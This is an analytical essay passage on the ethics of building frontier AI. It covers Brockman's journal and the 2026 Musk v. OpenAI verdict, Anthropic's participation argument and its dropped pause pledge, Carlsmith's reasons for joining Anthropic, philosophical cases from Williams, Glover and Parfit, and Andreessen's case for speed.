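Brockman has kept a journal since 2010, typing out his thoughts when he has a decision to make. Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages of it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked who he wrote for, he answered "Myself", according to Cohen's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. The journal is more revealing than the emails because he had nobody to impress, but people also use journals to try out ideas they later reject.

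In a 2017 diary entry, OpenAI's Greg Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not donated most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)). Musk's side contrasted this fortune with the statement in OpenAI's founding documents, quoted by The Information, that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

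Reports of the trial agree on the year of the entry but not the month. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, dates it to August, when Brockman and Musk were openly discussing a for-profit company. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses co-founder on billions in OpenAI trial* (2026) also says Brockman wrote it during talks about a for-profit subsidiary. But Atkins (2026), in *What Will Take Me To $1B?*, places it days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which would fit late September or later.

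The difference matters because a founder who is negotiating over shares would naturally ask what they could be worth, but the same question looks much worse from someone who has just told his main donor that there won't be any shares. Tom's Hardware quotes the lines before the question, in which Brockman called this the only chance "to get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Those lines fit the negotiations of August and September, when Musk was demanding to lead the new company, so Brockman was probably negotiating over shares when he wrote them.

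Even on that reading, money was one of Brockman's motives. In his sworn pretrial deposition, he conceded that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation and that "it definitely mattered" to him, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). On the stand, he said that having everyone read his journal was very painful, "but there's nothing in there that I'm ashamed of".

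He may be right that money came second, but neither he nor anyone else can easily check. He and Sutskever had proposed that each of them own 11% of the for-profit company, with a bare majority for Musk. An 11% stake would be worth $1 billion if the company were worth about $9 billion. If OpenAI stayed a pure nonprofit, he would own no part of it. The structure he thought best for the mission could also make him rich, so he never had to choose between the mission and the money.

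In their email of 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that during the negotiations they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years' time drive their decisions. Because they thought their equity was good enough, they wrote, they had not objected to Musk's control. This admission is more telling because the two founders identified a particular decision that money had distorted, on a question they considered vital to the world, and volunteered it years before anybody sued.

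### The entry of 6 November 2017

Musk's lawyers relied most on what Brockman wrote around the time of a meeting with Musk that November. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking and printed much longer extracts. The context helps Brockman more with some quotations than with others.

Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B-corp, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Musk was then asking Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, give him two more board seats and promise not to leave for some time. According to OpenAI, they never accepted. On this account, Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break, although his words can look like a confession in isolation.

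But Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, had already told him in September that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit structure. This was close to a promise, but it was a second-hand report of a preference, and Zilis added that the two men knew they would still have to give a guarantee. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that the judge cited the message alongside the journal entry when she sent the case to trial.

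Brockman also wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to steal the nonprofit from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI explains that its leaders were considering whether to remove Musk from the board, and that they decided against it partly because Sutskever thought it would be immoral. Musk resigned in February 2018. Before OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, it sent him a draft of the announcement, and he asked only that it make clear that he had no financial interest. OpenAI says it offered him equity several times. This was much milder than what Brockman had described, although the charity Musk had funded still became a different kind of organization.

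OpenAI has a weaker answer to a third passage, in which Brockman, writing for himself at the time, imagined a nasty fight over a for-profit conversion. He predicted that Musk's story would "correctly" be that "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting the conversion without him. The company insists that this preference was no secret and that nobody lied to Musk.

### Evidence of public spirit

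The founders' public statements about benefiting humanity were also meant to attract staff. Musk told Altman before the launch that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. In a call in September 2017, Musk said they must not lose the "moral high ground" when they moved to a for-profit structure, and four months later Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". These remarks do not show whether the founders were sincere.

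OpenAI initially offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year and raised this to $275,000 when DeepMind prepared to outbid it. Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. The researchers also got shares in Y Combinator, but several could still have earned much more elsewhere, which shows that money wasn't their only motive. It doesn't show that they were also motivated by public benefit, because a researcher might take a pay cut to work with brilliant colleagues or to join a new laboratory at the start.

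People can also cite a sacrifice as a reason to be repaid. In August 2017, when the founders were discussing how to divide the shares, Brockman told Zilis that Sutskever had in some ways contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned at Google.

Sutskever and Brockman's rejection of Musk's terms is harder to explain by self-interest. They said they were willing to give up equity and personal control to work with him. They then risked losing him, though by his own reckoning he had supplied 70% of the cash, because they thought his control of AGI would be dangerous for the world. They may also have disliked the idea of having him as a boss. But Brockman recorded the same moral worries in his journal, which he never expected anyone to read, so the founders did not invent them for the public.

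### What the court decided

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk asked the court to award $150 billion to a charitable trust and to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. On 18 May, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found unanimously that he had sued too late. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure.

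The jury's role was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have reached her own conclusion. She accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

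As a result, no court has decided whether OpenAI's founders betrayed its mission. Both sides overstated the outcome. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when. OpenAI's lead lawyer said the jurors had seen through a story Musk had made up after the fact. The judge had also ruled that the risk of human extinction was outside the scope of the trial, so even if Musk had sued in time, the case would not have settled whether anyone should be building AGI.

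The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk called the judge a "terrible activist" and said he would appeal. His company xAI pursued an appeal that summer in a separate case, in which it accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

### Mixed motives and promises

Even proof that Altman and Brockman cared only about money would not have refuted Altman's 2015 argument. Their motives matter more when the public has to rely on their promises.

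When OpenAI began, its founders did not have to choose between their motives, because a nonprofit that paid well and raced Google served all of them. When the cost of the race became clear, the nonprofit structure was one of the first things they were willing to change. The founders also did not keep all their funding promises. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding and said he would cover whatever others did not provide. He gave $38 million, and he stopped funding OpenAI for a time during the fight over control. Brockman, who had mentioned a $100,000 donation of his own in an email asking others to give, admitted in his deposition that he never made it.

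People may reasonably revise a promise when the facts change, and none of the founders knew in 2015 what AGI would cost. But some of the people who decided that the facts had changed enough stood to gain from the decision. Even if they were honest, they could have found the case for a for-profit company a little more convincing than it was.

In June 2015 Altman planned to give the researchers shares in Y Combinator. He thought this would reduce their conflict of interest, because their wealth would not depend on what they built. In 2019 OpenAI gave up that protection and offered its staff and investors a stake in its own success. It capped the returns, at 100 times the investment for the first investors. It also allowed only directors without a stake to vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the board could cancel all the equity if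 safety required it.

Because some people will be tempted, these rules give the important decisions to others. They work only while those others have the power to say no, and people dispute how much power OpenAI's nonprofit still has. OpenAI says the nonprofit controls the company and has a stake worth about $130 billion. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, in an analysis that Goldman cites, describes a restructuring after which the nonprofit's board no longer had sole control. Brockman may be sincere about the mission, but he could lose billions of dollars if OpenAI held back a profitable model, so outsiders have good reason to want somebody else to decide whether to hold one back.

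## Anthropic and the argument that careful developers should take part

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of them had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. They believed that AI could be catastrophic, and they justify building it with the participation argument, the claim that careful people should build dangerous AI because otherwise less careful people will. Altman made a version of this argument in his 2015 email to Musk, with Google as the rival to beat.

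The participation argument requires more than the replaceability argument, because the participant has to make a difference for the better. The replaceability argument is only that one person's work makes little difference, since someone else would do it anyway. A company that uses both is claiming that rivals would have made its advances in capability without it, but would not have done its safety research. This could be true, since rivals have strong commercial reasons to improve capability and weaker ones to study safety, but the claim is convenient for the company and needs evidence.

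### Anthropic's premises

The fullest early version is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company does not number its premises there, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. AI that equals or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks could arrive within about ten years.
2. Nobody knows how to train such systems to behave well reliably, and competition may lead companies or countries to use untrustworthy ones. The results could be catastrophic.
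3. Much of the research that might prevent this needs the most capable models.
4. That research therefore needs an organisation that builds large models and also gives priority to safety.
5. Such an organisation does more good through its research and example than harm by speeding up the competition.
6. So careful people should build frontier AI.

Anthropic argues that safety research needs large models because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. It also says that some safety methods work only on large models. One example is having AI systems debate each other so that people can judge answers they could not check alone. And if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. It adds that using another developer's model over the internet is not enough, because researchers need to retrain a model and examine its internal workings.

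These are good reasons to give safety researchers full access to frontier models, but weaker reasons to found another frontier developer, because a government could require existing developers to provide that access.

The claim that the good outweighs the harm gets much less support. Anthropic says that its research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology, and that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying outdated systems. It calls this a balancing act but does not estimate either risk. In *Anthropic*, a page of public notes on the essay, Matuschak objects that the company never discusses the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, all of whom will face great pressure to accelerate. He adds that it does not explain why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work.

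In 2023 Anthropic predicted rapid progress but did not quite say that nobody could stop it. It later made that premise explicit in a statement quoted by kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News. In it, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier. The commenter is unconvinced, citing the company's military work and arguing that the real danger is a monopoly by the rich and powerful. A developer can be careful about one danger and careless about another, so it matters which danger people mean when they call a company careful.

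By 2026 Anthropic was using reasoning similar to the argument for entering the race to explain why it could not promise to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones would no longer be able to study safety. This reasoning will apply for as long as a less careful rival exists.

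### China and Musk's spectator

People who say "if not us, China" make the same argument about a rival country instead of a careless company. Their argument is stronger if they fear that whichever government controls AGI will dominate the others, because then it matters a great deal who builds it first. If they fear that nobody will be able to control AGI, the builder's nationality matters only if one country would be more careful than the other, and a race makes both less careful.

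Even if there is a good argument for an American lead, it doesn't follow that any particular company should stay in the race. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another as well as with China. A company that says it can't slow down because of China has to show that China would catch up if the company did, not just that another American company would take its customers. American advances can also help Chinese developers, who can copy published methods or steal models.

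The Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable precedent, because nearly everyone kept working on it after they stopped fearing a German bomb. Anyone who builds something dangerous only because a rival is building it should keep checking whether the rival is still building it.

In June 2025, at a Y Combinator event for students and young founders, Musk said that he had dragged his feet on AI for years, then realised that it was happening whether or not he took part and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. His remark shares the premise that AI is coming anyway but leaves out the claim that he would build it more carefully. He has said elsewhere that his company xAI would make safer AI, but without that claim the remark expresses only a preference. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) defends a version of the participation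 argument but gives an example of a bad one: other people will build it anyway, "and I want to be part of the action".

### George the chemist

Philosophers were arguing about such cases long before AI companies existed. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagines George, a new chemistry PhD who can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and supporting them falls to his wife, which strains the family. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man says that he isn't keen on them either, but that the laboratory will carry on if George refuses, and the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research with much more zeal.

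A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce overall, will tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer and was certain that it wasn't obvious. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves that we don't have for what other people do because we failed to stop them. If George must drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans make that useful, his actions no longer express his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

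The objection that George's integrity matters little compared with a weapon that might kill thousands of people, and even less compared with human extinction, depends on George knowing what will happen if he refuses. He does know in the story, because Williams made the older man's prediction certain. A real engineer hears the prediction from a recruiter and can't be certain of it.

Anthropic also differs from George in two ways that weaken its case. First, someone will fill the weapons job whether or not George takes it, whereas the founders of a new AI company add a competitor. Second, George helps by delaying the weapons, which he does by working less hard than his rival would. According to Anthropic, a frontier developer can't protect people by being slow, because it needs models near the frontier to do its research. On that view, it must do the dangerous part of the work about as well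 as its rivals do and make up for the danger through its other work.

The older chemist was also too sure that the laboratory would stay open. In 1969, four years before Williams published the story, President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme.

### Harms that many people cause together

Jonathan Glover took up the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagines a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. Each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans, and so plainly harms somebody. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the first week. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts,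 as a fraction of the total.

This refutes the idea that one engineer among thousands contributes too little to matter, but it doesn't answer the argument that someone else would do the same work anyway. If another bandit was waiting to take the same beans, the villagers would have gone without lunch whether or not this one joined the raid.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong even if it makes nobody worse off, because it may belong to a set of acts that together harm people. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. He proposed looking for the smallest group of people who, if they had all acted differently, would not have harmed the victim, which in this case includes both shooters.

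In a hypothetical race between four companies to build AGI, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If any one of them stopped, the other three would carry on and the risk would fall only to 19%. If all four stopped, it would fall to 5%. Each company can correctly say that its own withdrawal would barely reduce the risk, but on Parfit's view they may still be acting wrongly together.

Carlsmith considers an objection of this kind and rejects it as a reason for Anthropic to stop alone. The objection treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing but all would do better if they all held back, and concludes that Anthropic should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow. He answers that some competitors say they will charge ahead whatever anybody else does, so Anthropic can't treat its own decision as though it settled theirs.

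That is a fair answer to the demand that a company stop alone. But the company still has a reason to help arrange a joint stop, as Carlsmith accepts. Parfit's shooters also do nothing good, whereas a careful developer claims that its presence improves the outcome. To judge that claim, we need to compare the good the developer does with the harm it does.

### A worked example

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20% without a certain careful company. When the company enters the field, its safety research, some of which its rivals adopt, lowers the chance by 2 percentage points. But competition from its products also leads those rivals to move faster and test less, which raises the chance by 3 points. The risk is now 20 − 2 + 3 = 21%, so the company has made the world more dangerous, even if its safety research is excellent. If the research had lowered the risk by 4 points instead,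 the risk would be 19%, and the company would have made the world safer. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, each percentage point of risk is 80 million expected deaths.

Starting from 20% doesn't affect the conclusion, since someone who starts from 5% or 50% still finds that the company adds one point. The conclusion here depends on how much the company's safety work helps and how much its competition hurts, though people who argue about whether a careful company should exist spend much of their time on how dangerous AI is. Nobody has measured the help or the harm, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because we can't rerun the last five years without Anthropic.

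Replaceability changes both figures. If a careless start-up would have hired the same engineers and caused 2 of the 3 points of harm, the careful company adds only 1 point, which is less than the 2 it takes away, so it was right to enter. But if the company's researchers would have done half of the safety work anyway, at universities or at Google, the company takes away only 1 point and the result is a tie.

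Carlsmith makes this comparison informally. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic. He warns that such comparisons can mislead, because they require imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. An informal comparison is probably the best anyone can do, but a feeling about an imagined alternative is weak support for exposing everyone to a serious danger.

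### Is advanced AI inevitable?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that other people will build dangerous AI if careful developers don't. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, go further. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the course of civilisation is already more or less fixed. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, they say, but these only delay its arrival.

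Their main evidence is that inventions tend to appear in several places once they become possible. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other's work. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, whose societies had no contact for thousands of years, both developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracies.

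These examples are good evidence that few inventors are indispensable. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, we would still have cheap aluminium. But the examples are much weaker evidence that people can't jointly decide against a technology, because nobody was trying to prevent aluminium or the telephone.

Barnett and colleagues also discuss past attempts to prevent or restrict technologies. Catholic monarchies failed to control the printing press, and the United States failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Countries could turn away from nuclear power because coal and gas also generate electricity, but nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

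Nuclear weapons are a less convincing example than they seem. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Many countries that could build them, such as Germany and Japan, have not, and South Africa dismantled the ones it built. Treaties and alliances did not prevent the invention of nuclear weapons, but they seem to have limited the spread, despite the overwhelming military advantage the weapons offered. The Soviet Union, however, signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them, so people have reason to expect rivals to cheat on an AI treaty.

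Scientists have also paused their own work. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group worried that these experiments might create dangerous microbes. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment.

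The Asilomar pause, often cited as a model for AI, is in some ways a poor one. It lasted months and covered a small field that depended on public money and had no products to sell yet. The scientists also never gave up the technology, which became the basis of an industry. But a careful AI developer similarly needs enough time to make the work safer before continuing.

Human cloning is an example of longer restraint. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many countries have since banned the cloning of human babies, and there is no confirmed case of one. Barnett and colleagues accept that this looks like a genuine counterexample, but they say cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. That is plausible, but one can explain away any successful restraint in this way, by deciding afterwards that the technology was not useful enough.

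They allow that people can delay a technology, which is a serious concession. The participation argument depends on the claim that somebody careless will build AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe, not just that somebody will build it eventually. If governments could delay AGI by fifteen years and safety research needed ten, it would not matter much that AGI was inevitable in the long run. A rebuttal from the Cosmos Institute argues that the belief in inevitability is closer to faith than to law and serves to excuse people who choose to accelerate harmful technologies.

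The founders of Mechanize also think full automation would be wonderful, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If they are right about the benefits, they have a reason to build it whether or not it is inevitable. Anthropic can't use this argument, because it says it might prefer slower progress.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, where he studied the risks of AI. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should think and behave. His essay about the move is unusual because he makes so many of the critics' points himself.

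He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic plays an important role in that. He writes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He believes that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try. He argues that medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the danger, and that the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop the technology anyway.

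He joined because he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. Frontier developers are well placed to do useful things such as publishing evidence of alarming behaviour in their models or supporting regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he is wary of counting on Anthropic to take such actions when they would badly damage its business.

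Carlsmith also separates the company's effect from his own. In the worked example, the company adds a point of risk overall, but an employee who works only on safety might still reduce the risk. He thinks some people he knows are right to work on safety even at institutions he considers more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. This argument is persuasive for someone who improves how a model behaves and does little else. But good safety work also makes a product easier to sell, and a respected philosopher on staff makes a company look more trustworthy. Carlsmith worries about the second effect, and says he wrote the essay partly to limit it.

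A reader asked Carlsmith why someone who would help evaluate Claude was comfortable owning shares in Anthropic, since he would lose a lot of money if he concluded that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and his family, and to keep reconsidering. His answer was honest, and few people in his position would have published it. But the conflict remains, and giving up the shares would only become harder as their value rose.

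### The case for quitting

The simplest reason to leave an AI company is that most employees strengthen whatever their employer does. Carlsmith accepts this as a rough rule. If the company makes the world more dangerous, a typical engineer there is helping it do so, and anyone who claims to be an exception needs good evidence.

People outside the companies may also be better placed to work for a slowdown, since a company has strong incentives to resist limits on itself. Hinton left Google to speak freely. Carlsmith negotiated the right to write about AI without Anthropic's approval, except when he writes about his own work there, but he still expects informal pressure. He also worries that so many people who care about safety have joined one company, where they may come to think alike, and that he is adding to the problem.

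A warning about AI can also be easier to believe from someone who has given up a job at an AI company than from someone who still works there, even if the two agree about the danger. When the leaders of AI companies say that AI might kill everyone, many listeners assume that they are advertising. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, warned that the development of AI doesn't look very different from science fiction films such as "Terminator" (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom*). Soon afterwards one of the company's leading researchers, who had not resigned, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%.

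The usual reply, as in George's dilemma, is that if everyone who is worried leaves, only the unworried will remain to make the decisions. This is a real drawback of leaving, but its size depends on whether worried employees change decisions while they are there. An employee who stays for that reason could write down in advance what would make him leave. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so. When readers asked him what conditions would make that right, one of them quoted a general answer from Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic. Karnofsky said that no capability threshold could settle the matter, and that it would depend on the evidence about the model and on what a pause would achieve.

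### The dropped pledge to pause

When being careful requires little sacrifice, it is hard to judge whether a careful company behaves differently from its rivals. In the 2023 essay, Anthropic supported its argument with a plan to make commitments that outsiders could check. Under these, it would develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrow its safety procedures.

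On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge. An executive explained that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company now promises to delay if it has a significant lead, for as long as that lead lasts, and to delay to match its competitors if all of them have strong protections. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best, but the old policy had seemed to require it to pause.

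Sources disagree about how strong the duty had been. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, points to an escape clause in a footnote. In the policy's first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global disaster. The second version let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that a pause by one company was never a main goal of such policies. But he also says that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company is responsible for that.

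Besides competition, Anthropic cites problems it had in trying to follow its old policy. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) describes models that passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused on such evidence would seem to be crying wolf. The old policy also seemed to require some protections for later models that no single company could provide, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

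Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could trigger a pause. This is probably the best argument for the change, since companies tend to underreport problems when they are punished for reporting them. It is also awkward for Anthropic to rely on, because the company would be conceding that commercial pressure could have distorted its judgement, when its whole case rests on being more careful than others.

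Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, was harsher, saying that Anthropic was abandoning a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). In her view, the company had always paid too much attention to distant catastrophes and too little to the harm its chatbot could do now. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure* noted that news of the change broke on the same day that the US defence secretary was pressing the company to give the military unrestricted use of Claude. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so Pentagon pressure is unlikely to be the main explanation, though the timing looks bad.

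Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break. Anthropic kept its existing protections and agreed to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. But they think the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers may copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They add that if the problem is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that would bind everyone. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace.

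Some evidence also favours the company. Within months of the first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar ones, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that eventually did. Such policies also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would be easier to misuse for making weapons if the policy had not forced many departments to cooperate on defences. He helped run that effort, so he isn't neutral, but the influence on other companies is publicly documented. Nobody knows how much safer any of this has made the world.

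The record on speed is mixed as well. Anthropic had a version of Claude in spring 2022 but didn't release it to the public until the gap with other companies' models had narrowed. Carlsmith counts this as a sacrifice. He also reports some evidence that early investors understood the company to have promised not to push the frontier, though it now does so. He thinks the company was genuinely reluctant and gave way under pressure, which he distinguishes from breaking a promise. But this distinction matters little when estimating how much a careful company adds to the race.

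The new promise to delay has its own weakness. It commits Anthropic to delay alone only while no competitor is close behind, and each capable company that joins the race, as Anthropic did in 2021, makes such a lead less likely.

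## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and the investors' case for speed

Anthropic builds frontier AI but says it might prefer slower progress. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks slowing down would be wrong even if everybody agreed to it. He co-founded Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers, and now helps run Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that buys shares in young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argues that technology is the source of nearly everything good in modern life, that AI will save lives, and that anyone who slows it down will cause deaths.

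According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was listening to Andreessen, who was about to appear at Schumer's forum of AI experts. Andreessen denies that his philosophy is political or utopian, but Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, argues that it is both. The ideas Andreessen attacks include "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management", which are hard to oppose without getting into politics. His firm was still promoting the manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it reposted the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it.

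### Growth and who gets the benefits

Andreessen thinks growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going forever, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", so he concludes that advancing technology is one of the most virtuous things anyone can do. He thinks AI matters most because it is a universal problem solver.

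The historical record largely supports Andreessen. In 1800 people lived about 30 years on average, and more than four in ten children died before they were five. The average is now over 70, and fewer than one child in twenty dies that young. Vaccines, fertilisers and clean water brought about much of this improvement, and someone who opposed every new technology since 1800 would have opposed these too.

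But this argument is about technology as a whole, and it doesn't show whether a particular technology is good or how fast to build it. Andreessen claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including the ones technology creates. In the 1970s chemists realised that CFCs, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Companies found substitutes, largely because governments agreed to restrict CFCs, beginning with a treaty in 1987. Solving the problem took both new technology and regulation, and there were years in which to develop them.

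Andreessen also answers people who distrust investors' motives by citing the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. The rest goes to everybody else, so Andreessen calls innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". This argument separates motive from justification, because a greedy investor could still do a great deal of good.

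However, Nordhaus estimated an average for American business over the second half of the twentieth century, and AGI may not fit it. Investors who hope to profit by replacing workers, the motive Aguirre describes, want to keep far more than 2%. The ratio also measures only how people divide the gains from a technology, so it doesn't account for who suffers if the technology goes wrong.

Some of the manifesto has little to do with benefits to anyone. Andreessen writes about the romance of industry, about adventure and conquering dragons. He adapts a line from the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, who wanted poetry to be a violent assault on the unknown, replacing poetry with technology. He also says the satisfaction of building something new lasts longer than wealth or fame. If he means this, he values progress partly for its own sake, and he would probably want to go fast even if the medical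 benefits were modest.

### Is delay a form of murder?

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that the deaths which the missing AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". He doesn't spell out the reasoning, but it seems to be this:

1. Some people will die whom more capable AI could have saved.
2. If we slow AI down, that AI will arrive later or never.
3. So some people will die because we slowed it down.
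4. Knowingly causing deaths in this way is a form of murder.
5. So slowing AI down is a form of murder.

The fourth step is the least plausible. Murder normally requires an intention to kill, and an official who asks for another safety test has no such intention. Merely failing to save people is not murder either. Andreessen's firm also invests in cryptocurrency, and nobody thinks it kills patients by putting money there instead of into medical AI.

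He can reply that stopping a rescuer is much worse than failing to rescue someone. If a man on a beach holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns, he has come close to killing her. A government that banned a safe and useful medical AI would be a bit like that man. But suppose the lifeguard's motorboat has faulty steering and there are children in the water between him and the swimmer. Holding the boat back to check the steering might be a mistake, but it would not be murder.

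Regulators have faced this choice with drugs. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug was already on sale in Europe, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world. Kelsey did not know it would cause this harm when she delayed its approval. If thalidomide had been safe, her caution would have deprived Americans of a useful drug.

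Andreessen's best example of harmful caution is nuclear power. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mostly through air pollution, even counting Chernobyl. Countries that kept burning coal because they feared reactors probably lost many lives as a result. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who would have lived. He is right that delay can kill, but the thalidomide case shows that it can also save lives, so not every slowdown causes more deaths than it prevents.

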